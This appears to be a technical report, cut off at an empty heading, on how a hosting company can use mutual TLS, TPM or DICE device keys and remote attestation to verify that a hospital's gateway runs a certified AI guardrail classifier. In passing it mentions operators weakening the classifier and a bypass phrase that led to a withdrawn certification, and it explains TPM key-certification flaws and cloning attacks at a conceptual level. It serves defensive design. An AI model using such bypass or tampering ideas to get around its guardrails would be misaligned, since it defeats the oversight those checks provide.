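# Mutual TLS device authentication and remote attestation of AI safety components against a registry of certified software

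## What has to be proved, and to whom

Remote attestation is a procedure for checking over a network what software another computer has loaded. That computer signs a report about itself, and another party compares the report with a list of what should be there. Mutual TLS is a stricter form of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. On the ordinary web only the server proves its identity, but under mutual TLS the client does so too, by showing that it holds the private key that belongs to its certificate. An organisation that relies on AI safety software on somebody else's hardware needs mutual TLS to identify the machine, remote attestation to check what the machine is running, and a register of the versions that a competent body has examined. No single standard appears to cover the whole arrangement, so engineers have to assemble it from published specifications, drafts and commercial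 products.

### A gateway in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys access to a large language model that a company hosts in its own data centre. Doctors and nurses type questions on ward computers, and every question and answer passes through a gateway, a small server in the hospital's machine room. The gateway runs a guardrail classifier, a smaller model that scores each message for danger and stops the most dangerous ones. Besides its program, the classifier needs a file of weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and a policy file, which lists the categories to block and the score at which to block them. The hosting company opens its service only to gateways that run a certified version of the classifier and both files under a valid licence.

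The trouble is that the company does not own the gateway. It cannot inspect the machine room, and the hospital's own staff can log in and change things. Before the company lets a connection through, it needs answers to four questions:

1. Which device is this?
2. What has it loaded?
3. Has a competent body certified that software?
4. Does this device hold a licence to run it?

The chip designer Arm separates most of these in the documentation for its Attestation API, an interface through which software on a device obtains a signed report. To check the device's identity, a verification service looks up whether the device is in an inventory and whether it is a secured production unit or a development one. To identify its software, the device supplies at least a hash (a short fingerprint) of each component it has loaded. The device should not declare its own certification, because the status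 of a given combination of hardware and software can change. Instead, the service looks up the current status of the reported combination. Checking the combination matters for the hospital because a certifier who tested the classifier with one policy file has learned little about how it behaves with another.

Licensing has to be proved separately. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general point with laptops. A manufacturer can vouch that a laptop is genuine and can report its own state accurately, and that state may be good, but a business still wants only the laptops it owns on its network. Likewise, a second hospital might run the same certified classifier without having paid for it.

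The four answers also go out of date at different rates. The gateway keeps its identity for years, while its hashes change with every update. A licence expires on a date known in advance. Certification can end without any change to the gateway. If a researcher finds a phrase that gets past version 4.2 of the classifier and the certifier withdraws its approval, the gateway still reports the same hashes as before, but the correct answer to question 3 is now no.

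Somebody also has to act on the results. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies security chips, states in its article *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that attestation has no effect on security if the checking service only writes the results to a log that nobody reads.

### Hashes, keys and security chips

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one of a model's billions of weights gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash that a machine records when it loads something. Comparing measurements shows whether two files are identical, but not whether either is any good. The Trusted Computing Group similarly observes that a software hash is meaningful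 only once it is tied to a real event, such as an audit.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but the public key alone does not reveal who the holder is. A certificate identifies the holder through a statement, signed by an authority that the verifier already trusts, that a certain public key belongs to a certain device.

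A signed report can be old, so the checker sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the device includes it in what it signs. If the right number comes back, the device signed the report after the checker sent the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may still have existed long before. For example, a gateway that booted in March can sign its March measurements in October with a fresh nonce.

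Measured boot means hashing each piece of software before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. They note that the kernel could then measure an application. On the hospital gateway, the chain would have to continue to the classifier program and then to its weights and policy file. If any link omits its measurement, the report contains nothing about what comes after. Nothing measures the read-only code that starts the chain, so the checker has to trust what the manufacturer says about it. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

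The measurements need a place where later software cannot rewrite them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that provides one. It holds registers that ordinary software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, which means that the chip combines the old content with the new measurement and hashes the pair:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the new measurement and ‖ means "joined to". After two loads, a register that started at zero holds H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂). Swapping the order or leaving out m₁ gives a different value, and the boot registers return to zero only when the machine restarts. On request, the TPM signs the registers together with a nonce, using a key that stays inside the chip. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, another component has to supply the measurements, so the signature is only as trustworthy as whatever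 did the measuring.

A TPM also leaves the running program exposed. An administrator with full rights could alter the classifier in memory after boot while the registers still held the boot-time values. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program inside the processor and encrypts its memory, so that the operating system and the software that manages virtual machines cannot read it. The main examples are Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA. The processor measures the code and configuration with which the isolated area starts and signs the measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the check on the signed measurement to three tests: the signature traces back to the chip manufacturer, the measurement matches a reference the checker trusts, and the nonce is fresh. The paper adds that passing these tests does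 not certify that the model made a good decision. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that a malicious host can still infer or influence what happens inside a TEE through side channels, meaning indirect traces of the computation.

### Who checks, and who decides

RFC 9334 names the parties in remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document outside the standards track. It specifies no message formats, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to communicate. The vocabulary is useful, though, because it separates jobs that a product may combine.

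| Role | What it contributes | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: signed claims about its own state | The gateway |
| Verifier | A judgement on the evidence, which it signs as an attestation result | A checking service that the hosting company trusts |
| Relying party | The decision to grant or refuse access | The company's model service |
| Endorser | A signed assurance that the device can measure and sign properly | The maker of the gateway's security chip |
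| Reference value provider | The measurements that acceptable software should produce | The classifier's vendor, by way of the registry of certified versions |

One organisation may fill several roles. The hosting company could run its own verifier, even on the same machine as the model service, and the chip maker may supply reference values for its own firmware. Arm instead splits the checking into three services, for enrolment, the device's production status and certification, and leaves open whether different parties run them. In either case, trust depends on stored public keys. The model service keeps the verifier's key, and the verifier keeps the chip maker's.

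The messages can travel by two routes. Birkholz and colleagues call one the background-check model, after an employer's call to a candidate's former employer. The gateway connects to the model service and sends its evidence. The model service passes the evidence on without trying to read it. The verifier compares it with the reference values and returns a signed result, to which the model service applies its own policy.

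In the passport model, the gateway first submits its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result. It may keep this result and present it to the model service and to any other service that trusts the same verifier. These services do not need to contact the verifier when they receive the result.

The choice between the passport and the background check depends mostly on how each handles outages and withdrawn certificates. If a passport lasts 24 hours and the certifier withdraws its certificate for version 4.2 one minute after the verifier issues the passport, the gateway can keep presenting a good result for almost a full day. The background check closes that gap, but it needs the verifier at every new connection, so a failure in the supplier's checking service can take a hospital's wards offline. The passport is better for privacy. Evidence can disclose that a machine runs weak firmware,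 which helps anyone planning an attack, and the background check reveals that detail to the relying party as well as the verifier. However, a passport has to be in a format that every relying party can read, whereas only the verifier has to be able to read forwarded evidence.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which the relying party runs a background check and then gives the result back to the device, which can use it elsewhere as a passport. For the hospital gateway, the plain background check is the better starting point because the company gets a result that reflects the registry at that moment. A short-lived passport makes sense as a fallback for nights when the verifier is down.

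### What counts as a safety component

Article 3(14) of the EU AI Act defines a safety component as any component of a product or of an AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the definition so that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A new Article 6(1a) adds that AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects such as convenience or efficiency do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)).

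Whether a classifier is a safety component depends a good deal on its "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the technical documentation and the promotional material, so a vendor's brochure helps determine the answer.

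The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are still a fair guide to which guardrails count as safety components. They predate the amendment and quote the older definition, but their reading of "safety function" reappears almost word for word in the new law. Their examples include a system that detects abnormal behaviour which may lead to physical harm, and one that supervises another system performing a safety function. Harm to health includes serious psychological trauma, but reputational damage and purely financial loss do not count as endangerment. On that reading, a classifier sold to stop dangerous dosing advice is a safety component, while the same classifier sold to keep patients' names out of prompts probably is not.

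Under Article 6(1), a component that qualifies falls under the Act's high-risk regime only if it also belongs to a product that EU product law covers, such as a medical device, and an outside body must assess that product. On the timetable the European Parliament adopted, the high-risk duties for such embedded components start on 2 August 2028.

Engineers use the term "safety component" more loosely, for filters against weapons instructions, monitors that watch an AI agent's actions, and classifiers that catch attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The European Union's amending regulation mentions similar tools under another name. Its recitals on sexual images made without consent list runtime prompt guardrails and content filtering among the technical measures and safeguards that a provider might use.

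This report uses "safety component" as engineers do, to mean software whose job is to prevent or detect harmful behaviour of an AI system, together with its model weights, rules and settings. This definition covers more kinds of harm than the legal term does, but it leaves out components that affect safety only when they fail. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. If a fault could produce carbon monoxide, the system is a safety component in law, but not under the definition used here.

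### Who might lie

Three kinds of people have a reason or an opportunity to make the company believe something false. The most awkward is the operator, which here means only the hospital and its administrators, though the AI Act also uses the term for importers and distributors. The operator can log in with full rights, edit the policy file, reinstall an older version, copy the disk to other machines, redirect network traffic and open the case. The motive is usually mundane. For example, the classifier keeps blocking a toxicologist's questions about overdoses, so somebody raises the blocking score and forgets to put it back. Or the hospital pays for one licence and clones the gateway for three more sites. Bicakci's threat list groups deliberate and accidental substitution of a model together, which is sensible because both produce the same mismatch when checked.

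Most computer security protects a machine on behalf of its owner. Here the owner may be the one who tampers with it, so the owner must not have access to the key that signs the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues state that on many devices, including phones, the user or owner must not be able to extract the keys or modify the part that does the measuring.

An outsider starts with access only to the network, where they can read, delay, alter and misdirect messages. They can also record evidence and replay it later, which the nonce defeats. But an outsider could instead buy the same model of gateway, run the certified software on it, and present that machine's evidence as though it described the computer at the other end of the connection. The signature would be valid and the hash would match, so the verifier must also check that the evidence belongs to that computer and that connection.

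A thief who steals the gateway can plug it in somewhere else. It still holds the right key and runs the right software, so the answers to the first three questions are all true. It can keep connecting until the hospital reports the loss and the company cancels the device's certificate and licence. With time and a laboratory, the thief can also attack the chip in ways that a network attacker can't, such as stripping off its casing, disturbing its power supply or clock, or reading secrets from its electrical emissions. Birkholz and colleagues reserve their highest level of protection for hardware that resists such attacks, and place an ordinary TEE a step below it. Extracting the key is far worse than stealing the box, because whoever holds the key can sign a report for any software on any machine. The hospital has physical possession too, so a determined operator can do everything the thief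 can while holding a valid licence.

This only works if the chip maker, the certifier who fills the registry and whoever runs the verifier are honest. An attacker who can change the reference values does not need to touch the gateway. Governments are a harder case. The Trusted Computing Group considers a state that compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build, and concludes that an opaque hash then means nothing to the customer. It proposes independent audits and public copies of the deployed software, entered in a log that nobody can rewrite undetected.

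## Giving each device a key and a certificate

The hosting company cannot rely on a serial number to identify the gateway that has connected. On many devices the serial number is stored in flash memory, where a user or a hacker can change or copy it (Trusted Computing Group, *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation*, 2024). If a hospital clones its gateway's disk for three more sites, all four gateways have the same serial number. The usual remedy is to give each device a private key that never leaves its hardware, so cloning the disk does not copy it. The device identifies itself by using this key to sign a nonce from the company.

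### A factory identity and a local one

The IEEE 802.1AR standard describes how to equip a device with such a key. Each device gets a DevID (device identifier), which consists of a private key in protected storage and a certificate in the X.509 format, which websites also use. The certificate usually holds the model name, serial number and public key, and the manufacturer normally signs it. The Trusted Computing Group likens it to a cryptographic version of the serial number plate on the casing.

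The manufacturer installs the initial identity, or IDevID, before shipment, so a new gateway can prove what it is when it is first plugged in. *IDevID and IAK*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation tool Keylime, describes this credential as meant to last for the life of the product. The owner can then add a local identity, or LDevID, which names the device in the owner's terms, much like an asset tag.

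The hospital gateway should have both the chip maker's key and a local certificate issued by its owner, and use the local certificate for everyday connections. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key*, a guide from an identity software vendor, explains that a service relying only on the chip maker's key can identify only the chip. Owner-issued certificates take more work because somebody has to put one on every machine, but the issuer can rename, replace or revoke them without involving the chip maker.

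The word "owner" is misleading here because the hospital has a motive to clone its own gateway. If the hospital's IT department issued the local identities, it could issue four of them on one licence. The hosting company, or the classifier's vendor acting for the hosting company, therefore has to run the certificate authority that signs them.

IEEE 802.1AR suggests storing the private key in a TPM but does not require it. STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM-IDevID provisioning profile ST1 description* covers a TPM that comes with an identity key, an attestation key and certificates for both. When a data sheet lists a "TPM", buyers should check whether it means a virtual TPM, which is software that looks like a chip to a virtual machine. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a virtual TPM does not imply any hardware root of trust. If the hospital runs the gateway as a virtual machine on its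 own server, its administrators may control the software that holds the key.

### Proving that a key is inside the chip

Every TPM has an endorsement key (EK), a key pair that belongs permanently to that chip. The chip maker usually signs a certificate for the public half. On most TPMs the EK can only decrypt, so the chip needs other keys for signing. The attestation key (AK) signs reports on what the machine has loaded. The gateway uses another key, the device key certified by the LDevID, in the TLS handshake.

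The AK is a separate key because the TPM restricts what it can sign. The TPM will not use it to sign an attestation message composed outside the chip. Without that rule, an administrator could write a false report and have the chip sign it.

A certificate authority (CA), the body that signs certificates, can't tell from a public key whether the private half is in a TPM or in an ordinary file. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes the usual test. The gateway sends the CA its EK certificate and the public half of its AK. The CA checks that the certificate leads back to a TPM maker it trusts, then encrypts a random secret to the EK and names the AK in the encrypted message. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both the EK and the named AK. When the gateway returns the right secret, the CA knows that the same TPM holds both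 keys, and it issues a certificate for the AK.

To link the device key to the AK, the TPM2_Certify command uses the AK to sign a statement that the device key is in the same TPM. The CA can then trace the device key to the AK, the AK to the EK, and the EK to the chip maker.

Anyone can buy a laptop with a genuine TPM, so this chain doesn't show that the chip is in the hospital's gateway. The Trusted Computing Group uses a separate document for that, the platform certificate, in which the manufacturer records which TPM it built into which machine.

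### DICE, where the software determines the key

Small devices often have no room for a TPM. For these the Trusted Computing Group designed DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, which needs very little extra silicon. The hardware holds a secret that is unique to the device and reveals it only to the first code that runs at power-on. That code hashes the next layer of software, combines the hash with the secret, and passes on the result. Each later layer does the same:

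S₁ = KDF(S₀, H(layer 1))

S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(layer 2))

Here S₀ is the device's secret, H is the hash function as before, and KDF is a key derivation function, which nobody can practically run backwards. Each layer makes a key pair from its own secret, and the layer before it signs a certificate for the new public key. Altering layer 2 changes S₂ and therefore the key pair, so the old certificate no longer matches the public key. An attacker who breaks into layer 2 learns S₂ but cannot compute S₁ from it.

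A TPM hides the private key even from the machine it serves, whereas basic DICE relies on the device's software not to leak it, as the Trusted Computing Group notes. With basic DICE, an administrator who gains access to a layer could therefore copy that layer's key and use it elsewhere. An extended version of DICE adds protected key storage but needs more hardware. For a server-class gateway controlled by its own operator, a TPM is the better choice for the main identity, and DICE suits components such as disk and network controllers.

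The other difficulty is that when keys depend on measurements, every system update produces new keys that need new certificates, as Bruno, Sisinni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Implicit end-point attestation for trusted channel establishment in the keystone TEE*. Their prototype makes use of this dependence. An isolated application derives its key from its own measured state, and a CA attests the application before issuing an ordinary certificate for the key. Any service can then infer from the key in a TLS handshake which software is at the other end, without having to process attestation evidence.

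That would save the hosting company some work at each connection, but the certificate would have the same weakness as a long-lived passport when the certifier withdraws a software version. The gateway is better off using the certificate only to identify the device and checking fresh evidence of the software it runs.

### Enrolment, step by step

For the hospital gateway, enrolment could run as follows:

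1. Before shipping, the gateway's vendor sends the hosting company the serial number and the EK certificate of the machine the hospital has bought.
2. When the hospital first starts the gateway, the TPM generates the AK and the device key. The private halves stay in the chip.
3. The gateway sends a certificate signing request. In Arm's *Use cases and rationale*, such a request contains the new public key, a signature made with the matching private key, and an initial attestation of the hardware and firmware. The signature stops an attacker on the network from substituting a public key of their own.
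4. The CA looks for the EK in the list of purchased machines, runs the secret test on the AK, and checks the AK's statement about the device key.
5. The CA signs the certificate and returns it.
6. The company writes a record with the device's serial number, the certificate's serial number, the EK, the TPM's firmware version, the hospital's name and the expiry date.

Skipping the purchase list in step 4 would let in any machine with a real TPM. The company uses the record in step 6 to work out which certificates to cancel if the hospital later reports a theft or a chip maker announces a flaw.

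X.509 certificates and signing requests have long-established formats, but other parts of this sequence do not. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft *Remote Attestation with CSRs* (2024) puts attestation inside the request, which lets a CA assess how well the device protects its private key before issuing a certificate. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre hardware designs, also has a draft based on signed requests, but it does not cover revocation. An engineer who builds the hospital's system today will probably have to write some of steps 4 and 6 from scratch.

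The certificate can be short. No standard specifies what an AI gateway's certificate must contain, so the list below combines the usual DevID contents with ordinary X.509 fields.

| Field | Value for the gateway | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Model name and device serial number | Leads to the company's record |
| Public key | Public half of the device key | The server checks the handshake signature against it |
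| Issuer and signature | The company's device CA | Shows who vouches for the device |
| Certificate serial number | A unique number | Lets the CA revoke this certificate alone |
| Validity | 30 days | Limits the use of a stolen key |
| Extended key usage | Client authentication only | Stops the gateway from posing as a server |
| Basic constraints | Not a CA | Stops the gateway from signing certificates for other machines |

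Software versions and licence dates do not belong in the device certificate, because the CA would have to issue a new one each time any of them changed.

### Public or private certificate authority

For years many organisations used ordinary website certificates for mutual TLS, because public CAs marked them as valid for both servers and clients. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) is ending that option by requiring every public CA on Chrome's trusted list to serve website authentication alone. Intermediate CA certificates disclosed on or after 15 June 2026 may carry only the server usage, and the cut-off for customers' certificates is 15 March 2027. Advice based on version 1.6 of the policy, such as that of the consultancy Encryption Consulting, gives the outdated June 2026 date for customers' certificates.

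Google has begun to enforce the rule. On 10 July 2026 it notified the certificate authority (CA) Firmaprofesional that some of its intermediate certificates broke the rule, as Firmaprofesional (2026) reported in Mozilla's public bug tracker. After detecting a violation, Google allows 90 days before Chrome stops trusting new certificates from that part of the CA's hierarchy.

Most CAs acted before the deadline. ZeroSSL removed the client usage from new certificates on 14 October 2025. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, kept a special profile for customers who still needed client authentication, but its *Ending TLS Client Authentication Certificate Support* (2025) gives 8 July 2026 as the profile's last day. DigiCert, a commercial CA, stopped including the client usage by default on 1 October 2025 but will add it on request until 1 March 2027, according to its *Removing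 the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*. Certificates it issues before then stay valid until they expire.

A private CA can continue as before, since Google states that its policy does not apply to CAs that only issue certificates within an enterprise. A private CA was the better choice for the hospital gateway anyway. A typical public CA confirms that an applicant controls a domain name, which has little to do with whether a device contains the right TPM. The hosting company can have its own CA require the checks in step 4, and only the company's servers need to trust that CA. The company can also choose its own certificate lifetimes, whereas Let's Encrypt is shortening its public certificates to 45 days over the next two years.

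The company must then guard the CA's signing key, because anyone who steals it can create a certificate for any gateway. CAs commonly keep the root key offline and sign device certificates with a second key in a hardware security module. If gateways from one hospital have to connect to several model hosts, a shared authority may be simpler. DigiCert offers one for communication among several organisations under X9, a certificate policy independent of the browser makers.

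### Lifetimes, renewals and stolen keys

Suppose the vendor has 10,000 gateways, each with a 30-day certificate that it renews on day 20. If the renewals are spread evenly, the CA handles 10,000 / 20 = 500 a day, or about one every three minutes, which is a light load. If the vendor enrolled the whole fleet on one day, all 10,000 gateways would renew together on day 20, so each should pick a random hour within a window of several days.

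| Validity | Renewal | Renewals per day | Time to fix a CA outage | Longest use of a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Day 4 | 2,500 | 3 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | Day 20 | 500 | 10 days | 30 days |
| 365 days | Day 305 | 33 | 60 days | 365 days |

The last column assumes that nobody checks for revocation. A thief who copies the key just after a renewal can use it for 30 days, but one who copies it just before the next renewal has only ten. Both figures assume that the thief can't renew. If a signature from the old key is enough to renew, the thief can keep renewing indefinitely, so the CA should repeat the TPM test at each renewal. A stolen gateway still passes that test, so only a note in the company's record can stop its renewal.

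Revocation normally works through a signed list of cancelled serial numbers or a query to the CA about a single certificate. With either method, a revoked certificate may still be accepted, because many servers accept certificates when the list is old or the CA does not answer. The hosting company runs both the CA and the model service, so it can more easily look up the device's record at every connection and refuse a stolen gateway within seconds of the hospital's call. The 30-day limit is a backstop for when the lookup fails. With a much shorter lifetime, a CA fault lasting a long weekend could cut the wards off.

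### Two flaws in the chips, August 2026

The proof that a key is in a chip is sometimes false. On 11 August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws in its reference code for TPMs, after researchers at Intel reported them. *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026) describes the first, which affects all revisions of the code up to version 184, from 2025. Sarvepalli's (2026) notice for the coordination centre CERT/CC lists AMD among the affected vendors.

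The affected code stored keys and unfinished hash calculations in the same area of memory. When a hash calculation took over a slot that had held a key, the old key's name stayed behind. TPM2_Certify did not check whether the slot held a key or a hash calculation. An attacker could therefore load only the public half of an external key and have the TPM certify that it was protecting the whole key.

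*CVE-2026-6726* (INCIBE, 2026), an entry in a database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the consequences. A local attacker with elevated privileges could get a CA to certify a false attestation key, DevID key or TLS key. The hospital's administrator has those privileges. With the private key in an ordinary file, the administrator could copy the gateway's CA-approved identity to any number of machines.

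The second flaw is a timing leak. The time a TPM took to decrypt a message with an RSA key revealed something about the message's content. By timing many decryptions, an attacker could recover the secret in the CA's test and pass the test with a key that was never in the chip. The attack needs about one decryption for each bit it recovers.

Chip makers have to fix both flaws in firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) acknowledges that this takes time because the TPM maker and the machine's manufacturer both have to take part, and it recommends changes on the CA's side in the meantime.

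To address the first flaw, the CA can replace the old test with one that uses a temporary signing key. The CA encrypts this key to the EK, and the TPM imports it and uses it to sign a statement about the AK. The CA then compares two of the AK's identifiers in the statement, which match only if the AK came from outside the TPM. The statement also contains the TPM's firmware version, so the CA can reject old versions. Some TPMs allow firmware downgrades, so the Trusted Computing Group advises repeating the check as often as practical.

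The surest defense against the timing leak is to stop using RSA endorsement keys. PC-class TPMs have had to offer elliptic curve certificates since 2020. Where RSA keys are unavoidable, the CA can set a deadline. If the fastest affected TPM needs 100 milliseconds for a decryption, a 100-second deadline allows at most 1,000 attempts, fewer than half of the 2,048 an attacker needs.

Firmware updates do not repair certificates that a CA has already issued, but short lifetimes limit how long those certificates stay valid. If the hosting company switched to the new test and applied it at every renewal, it would test all 10,000 gateways within 20 days, and the last certificate issued under the old test would expire by day 30.

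Physical attacks are harder to deal with remotely. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) describes a side-channel attack that lets an attacker with physical access extract an elliptic curve key from a TPM, and gives it a low severity score of 3.8 out of 10. Scores of this kind are lower when an attack requires physical access, but the hospital has that access every day.

### Devices that stay in service for ten years

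A gateway that a hospital buys in 2026 may still be in use in 2036. Its RSA or elliptic curve keys rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but anyone who did could calculate the gateway's private key from the public key in its certificate. The factory identity is the most exposed because the manufacturer meant it to last as long as the machine. The STMicroelectronics TPM, for instance, comes with elliptic curve keys for both identity and attestation.

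The danger starts later for signatures than for encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them in 2036, but a signing key broken in 2036 can't be used to log in as a gateway in 2026. The company is safe as long as it stops accepting the old keys before they can be broken and its gateways can generate new ones.

The second condition depends on the hardware. Version 185 of the TPM specification, from March 2026, introduced post-quantum algorithms, and the Trusted Computing Group expects a move from RSA and elliptic curves to ML-KEM. ML-KEM protects secrets in transit, so the endorsement key can use it in the CA's test. The keys that sign handshakes and reports need a signature algorithm instead, such as ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024. An ML-DSA signature at the middle security level takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic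 curve type in the STMicroelectronics chip. The difference will hardly matter on a hospital network, but it might for a small battery-powered sensor.

A buyer who expects ten years of service should therefore ask whether the TPM supports the new algorithms, or whether the maker will add them by firmware update. If so, the monthly renewal can replace the local identity without anyone visiting the machine room. The CA's key should change first, because an attacker who could forge its signatures would not need to break into any gateway.

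## Running the mutual TLS handshake

The gateway uses its device key and certificate each time it connects to the hosting company's model service. Every TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and check each other's identity. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current rules. The IETF published it as RFC 9846 on 11 July 2026 to replace RFC 8446, which many manuals still cite. The version number is still 1.3, and software built to the old text can connect to software built to the new one. The revision tightens a few rules. For example, neither side may reuse a temporary key in a second connection or fall back to TLS 1.0 or 1.1.

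The hosting company controls which gateways it enrols, so it can refuse any version of TLS older than 1.3. TLS 1.2, which is still in use, sends the client's certificate unencrypted, so anyone on the hospital's network could read the gateway's model name and serial number.

### The messages in order

The gateway is the client and the model service is the server. A full handshake between them runs as follows:

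1. The gateway sends ClientHello, which contains a 32-byte random number, the TLS versions and algorithms it supports, and a key share. The key share is the public half of a key pair that the gateway generates for this connection only.
2. The service replies with ServerHello, which contains its own random number, its choice of algorithms and its own key share. Each side combines its private half with the other's public half and arrives at the same secret. An eavesdropper who saw both messages can't compute it. TLS encrypts everything from here on.
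3. The service sends EncryptedExtensions, which holds the remaining settings.
4. The service sends CertificateRequest, which lists the signature algorithms it accepts and can also name the CAs it trusts. If the service leaves this message out, the gateway sends no certificate and the connection is like one to an ordinary website.
5. The service sends its Certificate and then CertificateVerify, a signature made with the matching private key.
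6. The service sends Finished, a checksum over all the messages so far, computed with a key that only the two sides hold.
7. The gateway checks the service's certificate, host name, signature and checksum. If they are in order, it sends its own Certificate.
8. The gateway sends CertificateVerify. Its TPM makes this signature with the device key.
9. The gateway sends its own Finished message and can start passing on questions from the wards.

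If an outsider has redirected the hospital's traffic to an impostor, the gateway stops at step 7, before it has sent any patient data.

The gateway can treat the connection as open at step 9, before the service has examined the gateway's certificate. If the service then rejects the certificate, the gateway gets an error on a connection that seemed to work. An engineer therefore has to wait for the answer to a real request to know whether the service accepted the certificate.

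### From the shared secret to the keys

The secret from the key shares does not encrypt anything directly. Both sides feed it into a chain of derivations, which in outline is:

S_early = Extract(0, PSK)

S_handshake = Extract(D(S_early), Z)

S_main = Extract(D(S_handshake), 0)

Z is the secret computed from the key shares. PSK is a pre-shared key, usually from an earlier connection, or all zeros if there is none. Extract mixes a new secret into the previous one, and D is an intermediate derivation step.

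Both sides then derive working keys by combining one of these secrets with a hash of the messages exchanged so far. They use S_handshake and the two Hello messages to derive the keys that encrypt steps 3 to 9. They use S_main and all the messages through the service's Finished message to derive the keys that encrypt the questions and answers. From the same inputs they also derive an exporter secret, which an application can use to compute a value specific to this connection.

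The gateway sends its certificate too late to affect any of these keys. The certificate affects only the resumption secret, which both sides derive from the whole handshake and can use to reconnect later. The gateway's signature and Finished message tie its identity to the connection.

### What the signatures cover

Each CertificateVerify signs the following data, where H is the hash function as before:

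64 spaces ‖ context string ‖ one zero byte ‖ H(messages so far)

The gateway signs a message made of 64 spaces, the context string "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify", a zero byte and a hash of the handshake so far. The service signs a message with the same structure, with "server" in place of "client". With SHA-256, the message is 64 + 33 + 1 + 32 = 130 bytes, however long the handshake was. The spaces block an attack on earlier versions of TLS, in which an attacker could choose the first 32 bytes of a message and get it signed. The context string prevents anyone from passing off a server's signature as a client's.

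The service's signature covers everything from ClientHello to its own certificate. The gateway's signature covers the same messages plus the service's signature, the service's Finished message, and the gateway's certificate. An impostor who got the gateway to sign a handshake could not forward that signature to the real service, because it would cover the impostor's certificate.

Replaying a recorded handshake fails for a similar reason. If an outsider records the gateway's messages on Monday and resends them on Tuesday, the service picks a new random number and key share, so the hash changes and Monday's signature does not match. The outsider also lacks Monday's temporary private key and so cannot compute Tuesday's encryption keys. Only the replayed ClientHello has any effect, because the service will answer it. Rescorla allows a server to send application data immediately after its Finished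 message, but warns that the server then has no assurance of who the client is or whether it is live. The model service should therefore send no application data until it has checked the gateway's Finished message.

### What the server has to check

TLS requires the service to verify the signature in step 8 and to end the connection if it is wrong. The signature only shows that the client can use the private key for the certificate it sent. Anyone can generate a key and sign a certificate for it, so the service also has to decide whether the certificate is worth anything. Rescorla places the details of certificate validation outside TLS, in RFC 5280, and leaves the interpretation of the certificate to whoever designs the application. For the hospital gateway, the checks could run in this order:

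| Check | Rule | Who gets in without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chain | The certificate leads to the company's device CA | Anyone with a certificate from another CA that the server trusts |
| 2. Dates | The current time is within the 30-day validity period | Someone with an old key that the company has forgotten |
| 3. Usage | Client authentication and digital signatures only; not a CA | The holder of a server certificate from the same CA |
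| 4. Revocation | The company has not cancelled the certificate | The thief with the stolen gateway |
| 5. Device record | Exactly one record lists this issuer and certificate serial number | A machine that the CA certified by mistake |
| 6. Authorisation | The record permits this device to use this service | Another customer's gateway, or a test unit |

The chain check must come first because until it passes, the names and dates in the certificate are unverified text from the client. It is also easy to misconfigure. If an administrator sets the server to trust the operating system's built-in list of CAs, a certificate from any of them will pass.

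For check 4, the service can add an extension to CertificateRequest to request a recent signed statement from the CA, sent by the gateway, that the gateway's certificate is still good. The hosting company does not need this extension, because looking up the device's record at each connection covers both checks 4 and 5.

The lookup should use the certificate's issuer and serial number, or a hash of the certificate, rather than the device name, which two certificates may share. A gateway that renews on day 20 has two valid certificates until day 30, and its record has to list both. The record can also help detect cloning. If one device has connections open from two hospital sites at once, someone should contact the hospital to check.

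TLS libraries normally do the first three checks when an engineer configures them to. Revocation often needs extra configuration, and the last two checks depend on the company's own records, so the company has to write those checks itself. A server that stops after check 3 has established that the company once issued a certificate for this key, which is also true of the stolen gateway's key.

### Certificates that are requested but not required

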